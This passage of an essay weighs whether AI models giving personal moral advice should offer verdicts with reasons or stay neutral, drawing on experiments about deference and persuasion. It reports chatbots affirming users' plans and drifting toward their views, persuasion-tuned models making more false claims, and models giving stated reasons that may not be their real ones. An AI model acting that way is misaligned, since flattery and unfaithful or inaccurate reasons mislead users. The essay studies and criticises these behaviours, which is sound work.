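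We don't expect Ruth to recount her upbringing before she gives an opinion, but the woman has known her for years and can guess much of it. Also, nobody raised Ruth to give the same advice to millions of people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) shows that developers' choices can affect users. Talking to a model set up to reason from moral duties made people lean further towards duty-based judgments themselves, which made them more negative about a range of proposed policies.

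Users need to know whatever would change how much they trust the advice, such as a deliberate decision to favour one disputed view of how to live, a commercial interest in the answer, or a bias that the company has measured and not corrected. The assistant may know none of these things, so the duty to disclose them falls mainly on the company. Telling users about every step of training would be pointless.

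Users can learn from a published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, what the company was aiming for, and critics can hold the company to it. But a rule about objectivity doesn't show how much weight the model gives to family over work, and models also pick up habits that nobody intended. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. No specification would have mentioned this habit. A reply in Russian is easy to notice, but a slight preference for family life might go unnoticed for years unless the company also published counts of the assistant's verdicts.

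### When sound reasons are enough

One could object that if the reasons are good, it doesn't matter whether they are the assistant's real ones. Rejecting an argument because of its source is a well-known fallacy, and the woman can check the argument for herself. The objection is right about the facts in the argued reply, since she or a recruiter can confirm them whatever went on inside the model.

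She can't check what the assistant left out unless she already knows it or asks someone else. She also can't tell from one answer whether the assistant would have weighed the same facts differently for a father. She could send the message again with the sexes swapped to see whether the verdict reverses, which would be worth knowing. But models don't always give the same answer twice, and a difference of 3.7 percentage points, like the one in the loan decisions, changes the outcome for only about one person in 27. A developer can detect a difference that small by running thousands of pairs of messages, which she can't do in an evening.

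Sound reasons that she can check may therefore be enough for her decision, but they don't entitle the assistant to say that those reasons are why it holds its view. It can avoid most of the problem by making claims about the argument instead of about itself. In place of saying that much of its confidence comes from a value it holds, it might write:

> The case for declining depends on giving these years with your children a lot of weight. If you give them less, the rarity of the job probably outweighs them. I lean towards declining, but I can't be sure why. My leaning comes from my training and may reflect things I haven't mentioned, so I'd suggest testing the argument and not counting my leaning as a further reason.

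She can confirm the first two sentences by thinking the argument through. In the rest, the assistant admits what it can't know. If she shows that the argument fails, the assistant has to give up the recommendation or say that it still leans that way but has no argument for it.

### What a neutral survey leaves unexplained

A neutral assistant gives no verdict, so it can't misstate its reasons for one, but something still determines which considerations it presents. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models which moral principles lay behind their judgments of everyday acts, then measured how much the chosen principles overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The overlap was 0.687 among three leading models, 0.420 among the human annotators, and 0.350 between the annotators and the models. The researchers warn that the principles a model states are not evidence of what caused its judgments.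 The results do suggest that if different assistants listed the considerations on a question, they would stress much the same ones, and not always those that people would raise.

The choice may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a finding that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. An assistant that did this in a survey might put the children first for a mother and the salary first for a father, without either parent having any sign of it.

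A developer could look for bias by changing the parent's sex and comparing the lists, though someone would have to judge whether a different order or a warmer phrase counts as bias. The user can ask the neutral assistant why it chose those points, but its answer might not give its real reasons either.

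## How users respond to an assistant's judgments and reasons

Even when an assistant gives its real reasons, a user can skip them. The argued reply about the promotion opens with its verdict, so the woman could read one sentence, turn the job down and tell the children's father that the AI had advised it. That would be deference, which means adopting a judgment because of who gave it rather than the reasons for it. If most users do this, the case for argued replies is weaker, since the reasons were supposed to make the verdict respectful.

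### Advice with the reasons cut out

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested how much reasons add to advice. In May 2023, 1,269 participants considered a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to block it. Before judging, each participant read a short exchange in which an adviser recommended either pushing the stranger or leaving him alone. The recommendations came from answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. For about half the participants, the researchers deleted the sentences that argued for the recommendation. They told some participants that the adviser was ChatGPT and others that it was a moral adviser.

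The table gives the percentage of participants who then said that pushing the stranger was right:

| Adviser | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without one | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation had a very large effect, but the researchers could not detect any effect from the argument. Yet participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 3.95 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out, follow whatever advice they get, and afterwards convince themselves that it made sense.

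If that were true of advice in general, the reasons in an argued reply would have little effect. But the trolley problem is a poor test of this, because everyone who hears it already knows the main reasons. Five deaths are worse than one, and pushing a man off a bridge is killing him. Participants who read only "push him" could quickly supply the missing argument themselves, so even the bare advice may have worked partly by drawing attention to a reason. Participants also had nothing at stake, and the experiment compared some argument with none, when comparing good arguments with bad ones would better test whether people weigh reasons.

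This evidence still counts against the view that adding reasons to a verdict protects the user. It shows, at least, that people can find an argument plausible without being any more influenced by it.

People don't follow all advice equally, though. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) tested how people responded to advice from GPT-2, an early language model, when they could profit by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people lie more, even when they knew an AI had written it, while advice to be honest had no effect. People seem to have treated the dishonest advice more as permission than as an order. If the woman was already tired of travelling for work, she might likewise take a verdict against the job as permission to turn it down.

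Advice from a much newer model had no detectable effect on how much real money people chose to give to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words and was far more likely to explain its recommendations. But people who had talked to it chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no conversation, and the differences were not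 statistically significant.

When the chatbot suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, well above what people in that group gave, so most of them can't simply have done as it said. But the chatbot hardly ever disagreed with users, so the result doesn't show that people resist advice they disagree with. It affirmed users' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged anyone outright.

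The same model gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials when the researchers asked it directly to decide. In conversation, it suggested smaller donations, almost exactly the size that human advisers proposed. This complicates the idea of deferring to an assistant's judgment. If an assistant's view moves towards the user's as they talk, she may mistake a better-worded version of her own opinion for independent confirmation.

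Maier and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off for it. The two findings can both be right, because following advice about sleep or a difficult colleague is different from giving money away.

### Arguments full of facts

Research on political persuasion gives the best evidence that users respond to what an AI says as well as to the fact that it takes a side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and usually how to argue, for example by telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or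 concentrating on facts and evidence.

Models told to concentrate on information were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed roughly 40% of the original change.

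*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found the same pattern when people competed with AI to persuade. The number of checkable claims seemed to account for much of the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and also helped explain why some humans did better than others.

People seem to respond more to information than to psychological technique, which is encouraging for argued replies. But a long list of facts can persuade people who haven't weighed them, because it makes the speaker sound well informed. Conversations in these experiments averaged about nine minutes. When instructed to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, more than any participant could have examined carefully in that time.

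Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings on a sample. The most persuasive set-ups tended to be the least accurate. When that version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Using a model trained to predict persuasion to choose replies also raised persuasion and lowered accuracy, although accuracy fell by only about two percentage points for the open models.

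The errors seem to have been a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. It wasn't significantly less persuasive either, so there is little sign that participants discounted the made-up claims. This is a weak test, because the deceptive version was only about 2.5 points less accurate than the honest one.

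The participants were paid, and they discussed British politics with models that are now well over a year old. The models argued for assigned positions, whereas an assistant that gives its honest view of a job offer does not. Still, the results suggest that if a developer rewarded an assistant for getting users to agree with it, the assistant would probably give more reasons, and a larger share of them would be false.

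The difference between the trolley experiment and the political ones may lie in the questions. Whether a policy works depends on facts that most people don't know, so new information can change their minds, but there is no missing fact to supply about the man on the bridge. The promotion decision involves both kinds of question. The woman may well weigh what the assistant tells her about the chance of another offer. But when it adds that closeness to small children matters more than the job, it gives her no new information to assess, so the bare verdict might move her as much as any argument.

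A short reply may show a user more respect than a thorough reply. If the assistant gives her three reasons and says which one decides the matter, she can test that one against what she knows, whereas she would have to take most of a list of twenty-five on trust.

### Whose values the reasons appeal to

A user can also agree with an adviser's verdict but reject its reasons, or accept the reasons but reject the verdict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dilemma very similar to the promotion, in which a parent must choose between a better job and more time with her children. Suppose she cares most about the people close to her. One adviser might tell her to keep the family time because being there is how she cares for her children. Another might give the same verdict because refusing now leaves her free for a bigger offer later. A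 third might appeal to her love for her children but tell her to take the promotion, because the extra money will help her look after them.

Park and colleagues gave 121 people in the US and the UK a standard questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. One adviser matched the participant's values in both its verdict and its reasons, one only in its verdict, and one only in its reasons. After reading all three replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas, participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

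People chose the adviser that agreed with their reasons but reached the opposite verdict 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the verdict 29%. So people were not mainly looking for agreement with their verdict. When two advisers gave the same verdict, shared reasons made no detectable difference. People seem to have liked being challenged on grounds they already accepted, so Larmore's advice to argue from shared beliefs would suit them.

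The experiment can't quite establish that, because no participant saw an adviser that rejected both her verdict and her values. Participants might have found such an adviser just as interesting. A participant's "verdict" was also only the option her questionnaire scores favoured, and she might have chosen differently herself. Most importantly, Park and colleagues asked people whom they would consult, not what they would do after hearing the advice. Wanting to hear an opposing view before a decision is a good sign, but a person may still ignore that view.

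In hypothetical choices, participants were more cautious about giving the advisers more control. When asked which of the three they would consult about a new task, they answered "none" 12% of the time. They gave that answer 27% of the time when asked which they would let draft a message, and 38% of the time when asked which they would let act for them. People with the strongest preferences between competing values were the most likely to refuse advice and drafts.

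The design of Park and colleagues' advisers suggests a problem with reasoning only from a user's values. Their software took a questionnaire score as given and produced an argument from it. A real assistant could do the same by asking the woman to rank family and work, working out which choice fits her ranking and reporting the result. Every premise would be hers, but she would have taken no part in the reasoning that led to the verdict, or asked herself whether she still ranks things that way. An assistant that mirrors a user's principles can therefore leave her out of the deliberation as completely as one that imposes its own. To include her, it has to show her the steps in its reasoning and be willing to question the ranking it started from.

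### Users who ask for verdicts

Experiments put a question to people who may not care about the answer. Sharma and colleagues, whose search of 1.5 million conversations with Claude came up earlier, looked at people who did care. Among other things, they counted conversations in which users handed value judgments over to the assistant. They graded each one by how far the user went:

- In mild cases, the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion on values but kept the decision in her own hands.
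- In moderate cases, she regularly relied on it to say what was right or wrong.
- In severe cases, she left moral judgment to it systematically.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. One week's sample from December 2025 contained 7,883 moderate or severe conversations. The woman's question about the promotion would probably count as mild. If she then asked the assistant whether she was a bad mother and whether her sister was selfish for not helping, and accepted each answer, the conversation would move up the scale.

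In the moderate and severe conversations, nearly all users asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" They rarely pushed back. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude was going along with it, not overriding them.

These numbers measure opportunities for harm. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user ending up with value judgments that weren't really their own, though they did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. But they could detect a borrowed value judgment only if the user expressed regret about it in the same conversation, which someone who has adopted another's values is unlikely to do. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that users don't adopt value judgments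 this way.

The grading was also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the levels, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. The scale had only four levels, including "none", so the two could still often disagree about whether a conversation was mild or moderate.

Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leaves a person with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions she wouldn't endorse. They note that children properly defer to their parents, and that patients can depend on doctors without losing anything. But they used a stricter rule when they tested whether the scoring models that help to train assistants reward replies that weaken a user's judgment. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such replies. If a user handed over a value judgment, a direct answer counted against the assistant, while a refusal, a question about her own values or a request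 for her consent did not. The scoring model they tested neither encouraged nor discouraged direct answers much.

By that rule, the argued reply could count as disempowering even if the woman read all of it and then disagreed. A rule like this may be convenient for grading thousands of replies, but it can't show whether open argument weakens people's judgment, because it already assumes that a direct answer weakens it.

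### Comparisons between neutral and opinionated assistants

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* makes a similar assumption. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave five language models four characters and had each model discuss six moral problems in each character, such as whether to report fraud at work. The characters were a Socratic questioner, a comforting guardian angel, a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. Coders scored three replies from each discussion, 360 in all, on six qualities. No users took part, so the results don't show how people would respond to these characters.

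The virtue exemplar ranked first only after Wu and colleagues multiplied each character's average score by a measure of how even its scores were. On the plain average, the Socratic questioner came first with 5.95 out of 7 and the virtue exemplar third with 5.64. One of the six qualities scored was value neutrality. To get full marks for it, a model had to turn the question back to the user's values even when she asked for its opinion, so an assistant that openly answered her would lose points however well it argued.

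Wu and colleagues think a good assistant should sometimes take a position the user doesn't expect and explain its reasoning, to prompt her to examine her first reaction. They also want it to help less as she becomes better able to reason alone. An assistant that gives reasons could do both, though the neutrality score works against this.

Some experiments with real people have compared neutral and opinionated chatbots. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that either presented both sides, agreed with everything they said or opposed everything they said. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more in the discussion that followed, but trusted the chatbot less. The change in opinions may show openness to argument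 or just the effect of pressure. The opposing chatbot also had no view of its own and argued against whichever side the participant took, which makes it closer to a sparring partner than to an adviser.

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with either a politically partisan or a neutral version of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, were more engaged and showed less bias, especially when its politics opposed theirs. But they gave the assistant too little credit, while people with the neutral version gave theirs too much. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) likewise reports that many models can take a more neutral stance that more users trust.

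This supports the suspicion that users are less critical when an answer looks balanced. An obvious slant may keep them alert, as a salesman's enthusiasm does. It doesn't follow that an assistant should be partisan, and judging whether information is reliable is very different from deciding how to live.

No published experiment seems to have compared a neutral assistant with one that openly gives its own judgment and reasons on a personal question of value. The closest studies use political topics, assigned positions or the trolley problem. Researchers could recruit people facing a real decision about a job and give each of them a neutral overview, a verdict without reasons, a verdict with reasons, or a reply slanted toward one option.

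To test whether participants had weighed the assistant's reasons or only adopted its verdict, the researchers could tell them a few days later that one of the reasons had turned out to be false. This would be a better test than counting how many people followed the verdict, because someone can follow good advice for good reasons. A woman who had declined an offer partly because another was likely should become less sure of her choice if she learned that it wasn't. If she stayed just as sure, she had probably adopted the verdict without the reason or decided on other grounds. Asking her to explain her choice in her own words would help show which.

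### Whether foreseeable deference changes what respect requires

Suppose such an experiment showed that most people who received an argued reply followed its verdict and forgot its reasons. That would be a finding about the users, whereas respect concerns how the assistant treats them. A teacher who explains a proof carefully hasn't disrespected the pupil who copies down only the last line. Galston's standard of full explanation allows for people who keep only the conclusion.

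Users' feelings are no better as a measure of respect. In the donation experiment, the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether the adviser was a human or the chatbot. Covert steering didn't make the Hong Kong ethics coach noticeably less likeable. An assistant that flatters people could therefore get much better ratings than one that politely tells them they are wrong and gives reasons.

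But what an adviser can foresee makes some difference to her responsibility. A surgeon may give her patients a clear and complete form describing an operation's risks. If she knows that they nearly always sign it without reading it, she can't excuse herself by pointing to the form, because it was meant to inform their judgment and she knows it usually doesn't. She has to find out whether each patient has understood, perhaps by asking them to say what could go wrong.

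An AI developer could be in the same position. If its own data showed that users act on the first sentence of a reply, and it kept adding reasons only to make its verdicts look respectable, it would no longer be appealing to users' capacity to weigh reasons. Klenk would have grounds to call that manipulation, since the developer wouldn't care whether its method revealed any reasons to the user. So respecting users' rational powers requires some effort to get the reasons across, as well as stating them.

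The assistant shouldn't, however, make the woman pass a test before it tells her what it thinks, since Cholbi's point about people who like to decide quickly applies here too. It can instead arrange its reply so the reasons are hard to miss, which requires nothing extra of her and doesn't imply any doubt about her in particular.

It could put the reasons before the verdict, for a start. It could also say plainly which judgment the verdict depends on and ask whether she shares it. Suppose that she reads the argued reply and writes back only, "OK, I'll turn it down then." The assistant might answer:

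> That may well be right for you, but my advice depended mostly on being at home in these years mattering more to you than this job. Does it, or were you mainly going by what I said? If it does, I can help you write to your manager now.

This takes her a few seconds to read, and she can ignore the question and ask for the letter. If she does, the assistant should write it. She has been given the reasons and invited to think about them, and pressing her again would treat her as someone to manage.

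Deference is also sometimes sensible. If a recruiter tells someone considering a job that similar posts come up every year, she would be foolish to insist on working that out for herself. Deferring about what matters in her life is riskier, because she will have to live with the result and nobody else can feel whether it suits her. But if she has thought for two weeks and still finds the choices evenly matched, she doesn't give up much by following the assistant's preference, since tossing a coin would be just as reasonable. She would have given up more if she had stopped forming her own views because the assistant always had one ready.

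The assistant can rarely tell from a single conversation which of these it is dealing with. The developer can study patterns across many conversations, and it has more reason to worry when millions of people hear the same leaning. If it found that users were relying more on the assistant's verdicts each month, it could have the assistant ask for their own views earlier and withhold its verdict until they answered.

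Users can defer even to an assistant that only surveys the competing views, by assuming that whatever it puts first matters most. They may do so more readily if they trust neutral systems more than they should. Foreseeable deference is a reason for an assistant to withhold its own judgment only if users think harder after a neutral answer than after an argued one, and nobody has yet shown that they do.
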